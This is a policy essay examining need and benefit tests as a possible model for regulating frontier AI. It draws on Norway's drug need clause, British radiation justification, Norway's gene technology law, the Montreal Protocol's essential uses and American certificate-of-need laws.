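Norwegian regulators were much stricter with cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that American manufacturers began selling in 1965. Companies soon developed many, most of them only slightly different from one another. Norway approved three between 1965 and 1971, under five brand names. In 1979 these were still the only ones in the industry's drug manual, and the agency had meanwhile rejected at least 10 others for lack of need.

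The agency could do this because it compared each new cephalosporin with every antibiotic on sale and required it to be the best choice in some situation. In a typical case under the clause, officials asked whether the country already had enough versions of the same drug. For the cephalosporins, they usually preferred ordinary penicillin, which was often cheaper and acts on a narrower range of bacteria, so fewer kinds have the chance to become resistant. Some of the rejected drugs might have passed if the agency had compared them only with older cephalosporins.

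Independent medical journals abroad often reached the same conclusion and called these drugs superfluous. But the journals could only try to persuade doctors after the drugs were on the market, when companies were already advertising them.

### Did the clause reduce resistance?

Norway has historically had less antibiotic resistance than most countries, and Hobæk and Lie consider the clause one of the reasons. The clause probably did influence which antibiotics doctors prescribed, since cephalosporins remained marginal in Norway while they became common elsewhere, and doctors seldom prescribe a drug that they can get only by special application.

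The evidence that the clause reduced overall antibiotic use is weaker. Use tends to be low across northern Europe and high in the south, according to *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Resistance in Europe*, so something besides Norwegian law must be involved. *Consumption of antibiotics in the community, European Union/European Economic Area, 1997–2017* compared 30 countries and found that the Netherlands, which had no need clause, had the lowest use outside hospitals, while Greece used 3.6 times as much.

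Recent trends also support this. Between 2014 and 2018, two decades after Norway dropped the clause, total use fell by 2.5 percent a year in Norway, 2.9 percent in Sweden and 5.2 percent in Finland, according to *Variations in the Consumption of Antimicrobial Medicines in the European Region, 2014–2018*. Norwegian doctors may have kept cautious habits formed under the clause, but other countries evidently achieved the same result in other ways. Norway also had other policies that encouraged caution, such as using the state wholesaler's profits to give doctors drug information from outside the industry.

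### A product that was no longer needed

The authorities could also judge drugs already on the market by need. Doctors once used hormone tablets such as Primodos to test for pregnancy. If a woman bled after taking them, she was not pregnant. In 1967 the researcher Isabel Gal reported a possible link with birth defects. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn et al., 2018) compares how different countries responded.

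In Norway, the gynaecologist Per Bergsjø conceded in 1968 that Gal's findings were open to doubt, but argued that doctors should stop using hormone tablets as pregnancy tests because completely harmless tests existed. The drug control board agreed and stopped approving hormone drugs for this purpose in 1970. British regulators had much the same evidence but issued their first warning only in 1975. A British health minister later explained that officials would have had to show that the product was positively dangerous, or something similar, to withdraw it, and that they could not.

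It is still uncertain whether the tablets caused birth defects. The Norwegian board did not have to settle this, because women lost almost nothing by switching to a urine test. But other countries acted against the tablets without Norway's clause. Finland refused to renew the licence for Primodos tablets in 1971, Sweden withdrew approval for pregnancy testing in 1972, and Australia, New Zealand and the United States took action in 1975.

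### Why Norway gave the clause up

In 1992 Norway signed the agreement on the European Economic Area, which gave it access to the European Union's internal market from January 1994. Under European law, regulators could judge a drug only on its quality, safety and efficacy. Norway gave up the need clause but fought hard to keep its state monopoly on alcohol sales. Some of the experts whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed described this as a trade, in which ministers protected what voters cared about most. A need test for AI might also face trade objections.

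Torbjørn Mork, then director of health, defended the clause in letters to ministers and increasingly in public. He had few allies, because most health professionals had never been involved in running the system and did not know it was about to end. The secrecy that had kept lobbyists out also meant that no group was ready to defend the clause. It was dropped in a large negotiation about other things, much as OTA was ended through a spending bill.

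### What happened to the market?

Supporters of the clause expected the number of drugs to rise quickly once it lapsed. Andrew, Jøldal and Tomson, in *Norway's National Drug Policy* (1995), credited the old policy with protecting consumers from useless drugs without any major conflict with industry. They predicted that the range would grow from 2,200 products to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few years. Brooks and Geyer found steady growth, with no surge after 1994. Applications rose from 214 in 1992 to 260 in 1994, then levelled off. The rise was partly due to companies holding back some applications in 1993, when they learned that the clause was about to lapse.

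Approvals did increase sharply, but not immediately after the clause was removed. Yearly figures from Norway's drug agency, reported in Furu (2001), *Drug utilisation in a public health perspective*, average 118 new drugs a year from 1990 to 1995 and about 235 a year from 1996 to 2000. This is compatible with gradual market growth. If withdrawals had previously balanced approvals and continued at the same rate, five years of extra approvals would have added about 590 products, for a total of roughly 2,800. The timing also suggests that removing the clause was not the only cause. The agency approved 128 drugs in 1994, the first year without the clause, and 253 in 1997, by which time Europe's new common approval system was speeding up drug launches across the continent.

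Brooks and Geyer found that many of the additional approvals were for drugs that copied existing ones or offered little that was noteworthy. But according to Furu's figures, approvals of drugs with a new active substance also doubled, from 19 a year to 41, and so remained about a sixth of the total. A new substance may still do the same job as an old one, as the agency had concluded about the cephalosporins, so counting approvals cannot show how many of the drugs were better than their predecessors.

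### Prices and quality

Drug prices in Norway fell steadily from 1994 to 2004, although some experts had expected them to rise. Norway was changing its price rules in the same period, so the fall does not show that the clause had kept prices high. Norges offentlige utredninger's *Rammevilkår for omsetning av legemidler* (1997), a government committee report, lists several of the changes. From 1991 doctors had to prescribe the cheapest version of a drug when the state was paying, and in 1993 the government introduced a reference price system for drugs without patents. After the clause ended, Norway kept the rule that a price must not be out of proportion to a drug's value.

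The clause does not seem to have held down total spending much either. Pharmacy sales rose from about 1.5 billion kroner in 1980 to 7.6 billion in 1995, or 5.2 percent a year after inflation, and the clause was in force for all but the last two of those years. The committee attributed the growth mainly to a shift towards newer, more expensive drugs. A need test does not prevent this, because a drug can be both needed and expensive.

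Some evidence suggests that the clause improved the quality of drugs in Norway. Norway never approved benoxaprofen and ticrynafen, two drugs that harmed patients in other countries before being withdrawn there. Research from 1990 found that an unusually high share of the applications Norway received were for drugs that American regulators considered important advances, perhaps because companies didn't submit weaker ones. Several evaluations concluded that important drugs did not reach Norwegian patients significantly later.

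However, some of the favourable evidence comes from people who ran the system. Bjørn Jøldal, who concluded that the short list had no adverse effects on patients, headed the health authorities' pharmaceutical division from 1964 to 1991. Harm from a missing drug is also hard to detect. Two similar drugs can have different side effects, and a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may tolerate only one of them.

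After 1994 the state still decided which drugs it would pay for, and hospitals chose which ones to stock. Many of the old judgements about need became part of these decisions. Officials had considerable influence because national insurance covered more than half of all drug sales. But the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Blue Prescriptions* found that their assessments in the 1990s were largely informal and open to lobbying by experts and drug companies.

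Italy later developed a more explicit method, which Brooks and Geyer describe in a companion article, *Can a medical need clause help manage the growing costs* (2016). Its medicines agency scores a new drug on how serious the disease is, whether treatments already exist, and how much the drug helps. A drug counts as innovative only if it offers patients something that existing treatments don't. The score affects what the public health system pays for, so a company can still sell a low-scoring drug to patients who pay for it themselves.

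### Did Norway rely on other countries' innovation?

Brooks and Geyer raise the possibility that Norway was "free-riding" on its neighbours. Norwegian doctors who used special licences were often getting drugs that companies had developed and launched for larger markets. If every country had refused those drugs, there might have been nothing to import.

The charge is fair about supply, but it is harder to tell what would have happened to research if more countries had copied Norway. A critic in the *British Medical Journal* concluded in 1985 that restricted lists of the Nordic kind were incompatible with a research-based drug industry, and pointed out that Norway had no innovative research departments. But Norway had only about four million people and had never been a priority for international companies, so it would probably have had a small drug industry under any law.

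Supporters of the clause argue that wider use would have improved research by making companies look for real advances instead of profitable copies. That is plausible for a company deliberately imitating a rival's drug, but less so when two companies start looking for the same cure at the same time. If one finishes six months early, the other may have an equally good drug and nowhere to sell it, and a company that foresees this might not start at all. Norway was too small to show which effect would be larger. A need test in the United States, where several frontier AI developers are based, would affect their research decisions far more than Norway's clause affected those of drug companies.

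### Which of Norway's conditions does frontier AI share?

A new frontier model can be compared with existing ones, as a new drug could, and a regulator could probably test two models against each other faster than doctors could compare two antibiotics. But the comparison would go out of date sooner. Penicillin was still the standard for new antibiotics to improve on thirty years after the war, whereas a leading model may keep its position for only a few months. Five years would therefore be far too long for an approval based on need to last.

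In Norway, companies applied to sell a drug for particular conditions, and the board could accept one use and refuse another. In 1970 it rejected Primodos tablets as a pregnancy test, but it let them remain on sale as a treatment for absent periods until 1973. A regulator could not separate the uses of a general-purpose AI model so neatly, because most of them are not defined.

Norway also controlled every stage of supply. The agency approved the drug, a single state-owned wholesaler distributed it, and a patient usually needed a doctor's prescription to buy it. An AI regulator could have similar control over models that run only on their developers' computers, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but it would have little control over models that people had already downloaded.

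Access to a refused AI model from abroad would differ between small and large countries. If Norway refused a frontier model today, Norwegians might reach it through a foreign website in minutes, without a doctor or an official deciding whether they had a good reason. If the United States refused one of its own developers' models, Americans might have no foreign supplier. American officials would also have to decide without seeing how the model had worked elsewhere, as Norway could with any drug that other countries had approved first.

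## How are nuclear reactors and gene technology made to show a benefit?

Ministers have refused a gas meter under Britain's benefit test for activities involving ionising radiation, but no reactor on the public register has failed the test. Two other rules are stricter in ways that matter for AI. Norway's Gene Technology Act does not let benefits make up for danger, and the international rules on ozone-destroying chemicals exempt a use from the ban only if it has no acceptable alternative.

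### Why justification comes first

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, bases its advice on three principles. The first, justification, is that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. The second, optimisation, is that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can, given the costs and the social benefits. The third is a limit on the dose any one person may receive. In Britain the limit is 1 millisievert a year for members of the public and 20 for adults who work with radiation.

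Justification comes first because the other two principles cannot reduce the harm to zero. Experts assume that even a small dose of radiation slightly raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer, so a source with no benefit does some harm however well its owner shields it. Britain applies this logic to a few products, banning manufacturers from adding radioactive substances to toys or jewellery even if the wearer's dose would be far below the limit. The AI equivalent of that small dose is the risk that remains after a developer has added every reasonable safeguard.

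### How the principle became law in Britain

Under UK regulations from 2004, nobody may carry out a new class of practice until ministers have found it justified. A practice is a planned activity that can expose people to radiation. A class is a group of practices with broadly similar benefits and harms, such as using X-rays to inspect industrial parts. The government treats a class as new if nobody lawfully carried it out in the UK before 6 February 2018 and ministers have not approved it since. Older classes continue without an application, although ministers can review any class when important new evidence emerges. Whether a product faces the test therefore depends on how officials define the class.

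An applicant must account for the technology's whole life. The UK government regards radioactive waste and the dismantling of old plants as part of generating nuclear power, so a company cannot claim the electricity as a benefit and leave the spent fuel for a later application. Applying is free, and officials encourage companies to apply before spending significant money. If the minister approves, both Houses of Parliament must pass legislation to give the decision effect. The builder still needs a site licence, environmental permits and planning permission.

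### The Rolls-Royce reactor

A small modular reactor produces less power than a conventional nuclear reactor and can be assembled largely from factory-built parts. The Nuclear Industry Association, which represents nuclear companies, applied for approval of a Rolls-Royce design in July 2024. It was the first such application for a British reactor design, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* (2026). Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, approved the design in 2026 for reasons given in the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*.

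| Subject | Evidence | Minister's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Nuclear power emits an estimated 5.1 to 6.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life | Major benefit |
| Electricity and jobs | The first project could supply up to 3 million homes and support up to 3,000 jobs on site at peak construction | Significant benefit |
| Normal operation | The most exposed members of the public must receive less than 0.3 millisieverts a year | Very limited harm |
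| Severe accident | A large accident in Britain could cost tens of billions of pounds | Low risk |
| Waste | About ten tonnes of spent fuel every 18 months, with no permanent repository yet open | Small and acceptable harm |

Reynolds judged that the benefits outweighed the harms without converting them into a common unit or adding them up. Officials could not yet determine the precise cost of the electricity, the exact quantities of waste or the final doses to workers. For the harms, Reynolds relied on regulators to enforce the limits later. That is reasonable for radiation doses, because inspectors can halt a plant that exceeds the limits. The public dose constraint is about a ninth of the 2.6 millisieverts that an average person in Britain receives each year, mostly from natural sources.

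There is less protection against the benefits falling short of expectations. If the reactor costs twice as much as its makers hope, it could meet every safety limit and still be a poor way to reduce emissions. Any public subsidy would need a separate value-for-money assessment, but that would test whether the state should pay for the reactor, without reopening the question of whether the reactor is justified.

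Officials compared the reactor with some alternatives, although British law did not require them to. They found that nuclear power's lifetime emissions are similar to those of renewable energy and far below those of fossil fuels. The Rolls-Royce design would probably emit slightly more carbon over its life than large reactors, and it would produce more high-level waste per unit of energy. Reynolds considered these differences too small to change the result.

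Alternatives would matter more under a need test, because Britain had already approved three large reactor designs. Rolls-Royce would have had to show what its smaller reactor would add. It might have pointed to factory production, which it said in its application would shorten construction and reduce traffic around the site. But a regulator would then have needed evidence that the reactors would take less time to build, and nobody had built one.

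### Fifty responses and a cancelled consultation

Officials consulted the public between 6 October and 1 December 2025 and received 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. They asked whether the reactor belonged to a new class, whether they had defined the class suitably, and whether the application contained enough information for an assessment. Seventy percent of respondents thought the information was sufficient. Officials did not ask whether the reactor's benefits outweighed its harms, and Defra (2025), the environment department, excluded wider nuclear policy from the consultation.

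The government had expected to hold a second consultation on the proposed decision, which would have let people comment on the balance itself. It dropped the plan because it thought the evidence so clearly favoured the reactor that asking again would serve no useful purpose and waste public money. The law did not require a second consultation. The first drew few responses, of which only one discussed greenhouse gas emissions and none discussed energy security, the two main benefits.

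Still, the cancelled consultation covered the part of the decision where experts have the least special authority. An engineer can estimate the chance of an accident, but is no better than anyone else at judging how much clean electricity would make that chance worth accepting. An AI regulator might likewise be tempted to consult on whether a developer's evidence is complete, then decide privately whether the model is worth the risk.

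### What has failed the test?

The Justification Application Centre (2014) receives the applications and publishes the public register. The register's entries run to April 2024 and list four new practices approved and one refused. Three of the four were large reactor designs, two approved in 2010 and one in 2015. An application from the company newcleo for a lead-cooled reactor was still undecided. An earlier edition, the Justification Application Centre's *Justification Register* (2012), also lists decisions from before the 2004 regulations, including approvals of the Sizewell B nuclear station in 1994 and of several others in 1996.

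None of the refusals was for a reactor. Applicants withdrew seven applications, none of them for a reactor, so the test may stop more products than the number refused. Companies may also decide not to apply when they expect to fail.

The refused product was a gas meter from Sentec, a Cambridge company. It measured gas flow with a small radioactive source of the kind used in smoke detectors. Sentec said it would be cheap and last about 20 years because it had no moving parts. The government was then preparing to install smart meters across the country, replacing around 23 million gas meters. Sentec cited official estimates of what smart metering would save.

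In its *Justification Decision on an application for the use of an ionising source* (2013), DECC, then the energy department, refused to credit Sentec with those savings because any smart meter that measured gas accurately would produce them. Officials in effect used other accurate meters as the comparator. They considered only the advantages of Sentec's own sensor, such as lower manufacturing and maintenance costs, and wanted more evidence of how large these would be.

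Expected doses in normal use were very low. Officials mainly worried that mercury in the gas supply might slowly damage the material around the source and cause a leak that nobody noticed for years. Sentec supplied theoretical evidence that the risk was low, but no physical tests in realistic conditions. The energy secretary refused the application because, given this uncertainty, he could not be confident that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

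Uncertainty therefore counted against the meter more than against the reactor. Part of this difference is reasonable, because inspectors supervise a reactor throughout its life but would have had little authority over a meter in somebody's kitchen. Another difference is that the government could carry out its smart meter programme without Sentec. Similarly, ordinary lightning conductors already protected buildings in 1995, when inspectors refused to justify radioactive attachments to them and began a programme to dispose of the attachments. In both cases people could get much the same benefit without the radiation, which suggests that officials sometimes apply the benefit test as an informal need test.

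### Does the test duplicate other checks?

John Fingleton, a former head of Britain's competition regulator, led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation. He concluded in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) that justification can add up to two years of work without any apparent advantage. Safety inspectors, environmental regulators and planners later examine the same issues in greater detail. Each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and the developer up to the same amount.

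Part of the problem is that officials ask for details too early. One developer said officials had asked how much water its plant would take in and how much it would warm the water it returned, although a company may not know this until it has chosen a site. Nuclear Engineering International, reporting on the taskforce's interim findings, noted that passing this early test does not make later approvals easier. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if it had to submit a benefit case before training a model, when it might not know what the model could do. If it waited until after training, it would have better evidence but would already have paid for the training.

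Fingleton also argued that a reactor with planning permission and a site licence could hardly fail justification. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate process and treat a design that meets their licensing and environmental standards as justified. This is a strong argument against examining cooling water twice, but a weaker one against asking about benefits at all, because the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. British planning policy also assumes that the country needs nuclear power. If ministers have already decided the question of need in their energy policy, a later test will look redundant even if they decided it badly.

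The review made two main recommendations on justification. Parliament should treat any reactor as justified once it has planning permission, a site licence or a completed second stage of the regulators' design assessment. Ministers should also declare that electricity generation by light-water reactors, the most common type, is justified as a single class. Fingleton pointed out that the maker of a new CT scanner does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. The practice of judging reactors one by one comes from a 2009 ministerial decision, and a lawyer's opinion cited in the review found that the law does not require it.

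The UK government published its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), in March. It accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, according to a law firm's summary, also titled *Building our nuclear nation* (Minhinick, 2026). Ministers expect to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, subject to the legislative timetable (World Nuclear News, *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Rolls-Royce application went through the full process.

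### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 covers genetically modified organisms, such as crops with added genes. Under section 10, the authorities may approve a release into the environment only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment. They must also give considerable weight to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development. The Act's stated purpose includes ensuring that the use of these organisms is ethically justifiable.

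Norway's process differs from British justification mainly in the order of these steps. A British minister can approve a practice that harms some people if it benefits others more, subject to later safety limits. Norway could not approve a crop that threatened wild plants, even if it would make food cheaper. The Norwegian order would stop an AI developer from using a promised cure to excuse a catastrophic risk, but no frontier model could meet a standard of no risk if officials read it literally.

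Norway's impact assessment regulations also include questions that belong in a need test: whether there is a demand or need for the product, whether it would help solve a social problem, and whether it is significantly better than similar products already on the market. Officials weigh the answers but don't require a product to meet every criterion. Norway has allowed florists to import carnations genetically modified to be purple, which would be hard to explain if every product had to solve a social problem. A cut flower poses almost no danger to the environment, so a small benefit can be enough.

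This flexible approach resembles the lenient version of a need test, and it doesn't force officials to reject harmless products as frivolous. But applicants cannot tell how much benefit they must show. Drug companies had the same difficulty under Norway's earlier medical need clause.

### Essential uses of banned chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty of 1987, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1992 its member countries agreed, in Decision IV/25, on when to allow continued production for an essential use. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, users must take all economically feasible steps to reduce the amount they need and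 the resulting emissions, and countries may allow new production only if existing or recycled stocks are inadequate.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a government nominates a use of a banned chemical for exemption, a panel of technical experts reviews it, and the member countries decide together. They allowed manufacturers to keep using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in asthma inhalers for years after banning them for other uses, because patients needed time to switch to CFC-free inhalers. In 1993 they authorised no new production of halons for developed countries for 1994. Halons are firefighting chemicals that could save lives, but most users had alternatives and the rest could draw on existing stocks.

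This is a full need test, and it worked on products with strong arguments in their favour. It was also easier to apply than a need test on new technology would be. The countries had already agreed to ban the chemicals, so officials only had to decide whether a particular group of users could manage without them, not whether CFCs were good for society overall. The European Commission adopted similar criteria in 2024 to guide future laws on the most harmful chemicals.

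An AI regulator could copy the method by restricting a dangerous ability and exempting particular uses. If it banned models that can break into computer networks without human help, a company that tests hospitals' defences could apply for an exemption, but would have to show that weaker models could not find the same flaws. A copy of a model, unlike the CFC in an inhaler, can be reused for any number of other purposes, so the exemption would work only if the developer controlled access and checked what the company was doing.

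### Can a government check a technology it favours?

British law bars ministers from deciding on practices they promote. The energy department is responsible for nuclear power, so the environment secretary has decided nuclear applications since 2020. When the Home Office wanted to X-ray people whose age was in dispute, the Ministry of Justice approved it.

The department that decides whether a reactor is justified is separate from those that promote it, but they all belong to the same government. In 2021 a public funding body awarded the Rolls-Royce design a grant of up to £210 million. A state-owned company later chose Rolls-Royce as its preferred partner for Britain's first small reactors. In November 2025, while the environment department's consultation was still open, the government announced that it expected to build them at Wylfa in Wales. To refuse, Reynolds would have had to block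 a project that her colleagues had already announced. Instead, she counted its jobs and electricity among the benefits.

Reynolds may still have been right. Low-carbon electricity may well be worth a very small dose of radiation, and a company with a poor design might never apply. But a long run of approvals cannot show whether ministers would refuse a bad reactor. The test more dependably puts the reasoning on record. Because Reynolds had to publish hers, critics can read that the reactor would produce more high-level waste per unit of energy than larger ones, and can use this if better evidence about waste emerges.

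An AI regulator would face similar pressure in any country whose government wanted its own developers to beat foreign rivals. A minister who believed that national security depended on leading in AI would be unlikely to declare frontier models unjustified. Refusing one model would be easier if officials could point to an adequate alternative, as the energy department did when it refused Sentec's meter while promoting smart meters. This is an advantage of a need test over a benefit test, because it lets a government refuse a product without rejecting the whole technology.

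### What would be a class of practice in AI?

If officials treated all general-purpose models as one class, the test would have almost no effect. People have used such models for years, so under a rule like Britain's, the class would count as existing and every new model could skip the test. Fingleton's proposed class for light-water reactors would let most nuclear plants skip it in the same way.

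At the other extreme, each model could be a class of its own. Reynolds's approval covers a reactor that uses a certain fuel and coolant and is "currently known as the RR SMR". It allows any number of identical units, on the reasoning that building more of them scales up the same benefits and harms. An AI developer can change a model's behaviour through further training without changing its name, so the regulator would have to decide how much change requires a new application. The benefits and harms of a model also may not grow at the same rate as more people use it. If one criminal group can use a model to design a dangerous virus, a thousand more users add much less to that danger than the first did, while the benefits may keep growing with each honest customer.

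A class based on abilities and access would come closer to the British idea of grouping practices with similar effects. One class might be publicly available models that can break into well-defended networks, and another might be the same models offered only to vetted defenders. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but would belong to different classes because their filters and permitted users differ. Once officials had approved a class, later models in it would need only a safety test, so developers would not have to show a benefit again for every small improvement.

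Developers would then have a strong reason to argue that a new model belonged to an old class. In 2010 Sentec asked officials to treat its meter as an existing practice. It applied for a full assessment in January 2012, and that October officials ruled that the meter was not an existing practice. In the Rolls-Royce consultation, about a fifth of respondents thought the reactor was an existing type, but the government disagreed, partly because Britain had no small modular reactors in operation. An AI regulator would need its own tests of what a model can do, because a developer could understate a new ability to avoid having to show that anyone benefits from it. The regulator would also need a power like Britain's to reopen an approved class, in case users discovered a dangerous ability after release.

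## Do need tests end up protecting established firms?

Need tests have generally protected established firms from new competitors. Under American certificate-of-need laws, hospitals and clinics must prove a need before they open or expand, and most studies find that these laws leave existing hospitals with fewer rivals. For nearly forty years, the federal board that licensed airlines admitted no new carriers to the main domestic routes. Protection did not reliably make established firms more profitable, and researchers disagree about how much the hospital laws harm patients. A need test for AI would give the leading developers similar advantages over newcomers unless its drafters limited those advantages.

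### How a need test can be captured

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions come to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation, partly because it can keep rivals out. Capture does not require bribery. Suppose a new scanning clinic would cost the local hospital $1 million a year in lost business and save 100,000 patients $15 each, or $1.5 million in total. The hospital will hire a lawyer to fight the clinic's application, but hardly any patients will take a day off work to support it.

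An established firm can block a rival's product more easily under a need test than under a safety test, because it doesn't have to find anything dangerous about the product. It can argue that its own customers are already satisfied, and it holds most of the evidence. A hospital, for example, has records of how many patients it treated and how long they waited.

An established firm can also change the evidence used to judge need. *Certificate of Need* (Slivinski and Mitchell, 2026) describes formulas that direct officials to refuse an application when existing facilities are not busy enough, so a hospital can make a refusal more likely by keeping its own machines idle. Some hospitals drop their objections once the applicant agrees to stay out of their territory. Such a deal would normally break antitrust law, but here it is part of a state procedure.

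### How hospitals oppose their rivals

New York passed the first certificate-of-need law for health care in 1964. Ten years later Congress threatened to withhold federal money from states without one, and almost every state complied. Insurers and the government then paid hospitals for whatever costs they ran up, so a hospital had little reason to avoid buying unnecessary beds and some reason to fill them. Medicare moved to fixed payments for each diagnosis in 1983, which weakened this argument, and Congress dropped its requirement in 1986. Even so, 35 states and the District of Columbia still had such laws in January 2024, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?*

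Most of these states let competitors intervene. In Connecticut, three people can force a public hearing by requesting one in writing. Applicants often hire consultants. One North Carolina firm said it charged at least $27,000 to prepare an application and a hearing, and up to $300,000 for an appeal.

The best figures on objections come from Kentucky, where researchers examined 262 applications made between January 2019 and May 2023. Of the applications that needed a formal review, officials refused 16 percent of those that were unopposed and 57 percent of those that were opposed. Decisions took an average of 5.4 months without opposition and 10.2 months with it. Established providers submitted about three quarters of all applications, and most of theirs qualified for a quicker review that did not require them to show need or allow competitors to object.

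Courtemanche and Garuccio warn against attributing the whole gap in refusals to the objections, because hospitals may object most often to applications that are weak anyway. On the other hand, the refusal figures exclude applicants who give up and clinics that never apply, and nobody can count the latter. In West Virginia, officials refused only 4 percent of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17 percent because competitors opposed them.

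Published approval rates also conflict. Slivinski and Mitchell cite an analysis that found rates of 51 percent in Virginia and 57 percent in Georgia. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite another that found rates of at least 78 percent in seven states, including Virginia and Georgia. The two analyses may cover different years or treat withdrawn applications differently, but they give very different impressions of how strict these laws are.

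### Three reviews of the evidence

In *Certificate of need laws*, Conover and Bailey (2020) reviewed 90 articles and tried to value all the laws' effects in dollars. The articles disagreed. Of the 11 studies on deaths, three found that the laws reduced them, three found that deaths rose, and five found no effect. On access to care, nine studies were favourable, 16 were unfavourable and two found no effect. Valuing an extra year of healthy life at $239,000, they estimated that the laws produced $3.6 billion in benefits and $3.9 billion in costs in 2008, so costs exceeded benefits by about 8 percent.

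The review also estimated a 54 percent chance that the benefits were larger than the costs. Both results can be true because the possible losses are bigger than the possible gains. A bet with a 54 percent chance of winning $1.5 billion and a 46 percent chance of losing $2.4 billion would lose about $300 million on average. Plausible results range from a net gain of $3.6 billion a year to a net loss of $6 billion, so the review gives only weak support for repeal. Its literature search also stopped in 2010.

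In *Certificate-of-Need laws in healthcare*, Mitchell (2025) reviews 128 papers containing more than 450 statistical tests and calls the evidence that the laws fail "overwhelming". In a later update by Slivinski and Mitchell, 53 percent of the 448 tests they could classify as good or bad news linked the laws to a bad outcome, such as higher spending or worse care, and 12 percent to a good one. They also picked out 42 studies that followed states before and after a repeal or reform. About two thirds of these found an improvement, and only one found that things got worse.

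Courtemanche and Garuccio gave more weight to studies that could separate the effect of the laws from other differences between states. Some of these studies compare changes in states that repealed their laws with changes in states that kept them. Others compare places on either side of a state border.

| Outcome under certificate-of-need laws | All studies | Studies with stronger designs |
|---|---|---|
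| Competing facilities and programmes | 16 found fewer, 4 no clear effect | 7 fewer, 3 no clear effect |
| Operations per hospital | 14 found more | 5 more |
| Hospital efficiency | 10 found it lower, 1 higher, 6 no clear effect | 3 lower |
| Prices | 8 studies with conflicting results | None |
| Quality of care given only in hospitals | Almost all worse or mixed | 5 of 6 worse |
| Quality of care also given elsewhere | 5 of 7 better | 1 study, better |

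There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the laws keep competitors out, but only weak evidence that they raise prices. The first version of Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, *How Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Affect Hospitals?* (2025), concluded only that the laws restrict entry "in at least some cases". The revision states more firmly that most of the evidence points to restricted entry.

Most studies find that hospitals in states with certificate-of-need laws have lower profits than hospitals elsewhere, or no different, although we would expect higher profits if the laws simply enriched established hospitals. Courtemanche and Garuccio calculated average operating margins for 2024 of 5.1 percent in states with the laws and 5.9 percent in states without them. One likely reason is that established hospitals also need permission to expand, so they gain patients but cannot always add the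 beds and machines to treat them cheaply. Another is that hospitals cannot freely raise prices, because the government sets some and insurers negotiate the rest.

### Why the reviews disagree

The reviewers mostly read the same studies. One of their disagreements, over results that show no effect, is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Mitchell treats these results as failures because the laws were supposed to achieve something. Courtemanche and Garuccio reply that repeal is the change that needs defending, and that an earlier count by Mitchell could equally mean that repeal fails to improve matters 49 percent of the time.

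Another disagreement is over what counts as a bad outcome. In Slivinski and Mitchell's count, 80 percent of 88 tests found that the laws reduced the availability of services. But the laws were meant to prevent unnecessary beds and machines, so a reduction could be a success. To call it a failure, a researcher has to show that patients needed the missing beds and machines.

Simple comparisons between states can also mislead. Slivinski and Mitchell compared poorer rural counties and found 21.5 hospitals per 100,000 people in states without certificate laws for hospitals and 7.4 in states with them. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a consultant's study that attributes such gaps to population density, because states without the laws tend to be more thinly populated and people spread over a large area need more hospitals. That study found no difference in the number of hospitals for a given area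 of land.

Both sides have interests in the result. Mitchell's review appeared in an academic journal, but his earlier one, *Do Certificate-of-Need Laws Limit Spending?*, came from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre where he was a fellow. The libertarian Cato Institute published his work with Slivinski. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that challenges these laws in court, published the Kentucky figures and keeps a list of the research, *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies*. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members the laws protect, funded Courtemanche and Garuccio. Their review is still useful to critics, because it finds that the laws restrict competition and probably make hospitals less efficient.

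### The best case for certificate-of-need laws

American hospitals must treat emergencies whether or not the patient can pay, and many lose money on patients with public insurance. They cover the losses with profitable work such as routine joint surgery. A specialist surgery centre can take the profitable patients and leave the hospital with the rest. When six states stopped requiring certificates of need for these centres, the number of centres rose by more than 40 percent. Defenders of the requirement argue that, without some protection, hospitals in poor areas would close their maternity wards or shut down.

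Researchers have not established whether repealing need tests causes closures. The consultant's study reported that Ohio lost 14 hospitals with maternity programmes after repeal, but did not show that repeal caused the losses. The study of surgery centres found no evidence of extra closures in rural areas, but its estimate was so imprecise that repeal could have more than doubled the closure rate without the researchers detecting it.

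Officials may also screen out unsafe clinics, which would explain the better results for care outside hospitals. They could do this with a safety test that doesn't consider need. Legislators could likewise subsidise struggling hospitals directly, which would let voters see what the protection costs. However, they can keep out a competitor without raising the new taxes that a subsidy requires.

### The airlines that never got a certificate

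Under a 1938 law, an airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly an interstate route. To get one, it had to prove that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service, but airlines already flying could get certificates without proving need. Sixteen of them became the trunk airlines, which flew the main domestic routes.

*Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that the board had never granted a trunk certificate to a new domestic airline. Since 1950, 79 companies had applied, often offering lower fares, and all had failed. The board did admit new airlines to serve small cities, but it limited how much they competed with the trunks. *40 Years of Airline Deregulation* (Rose, 2018) notes that most routes had only one or two airlines, and that after 1969 the board informally stopped awarding new routes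 even to existing carriers.

Mergers meanwhile reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to ten. Rose counts 11 remaining, apparently because she includes Pan Am, which flew only international routes in 1938.

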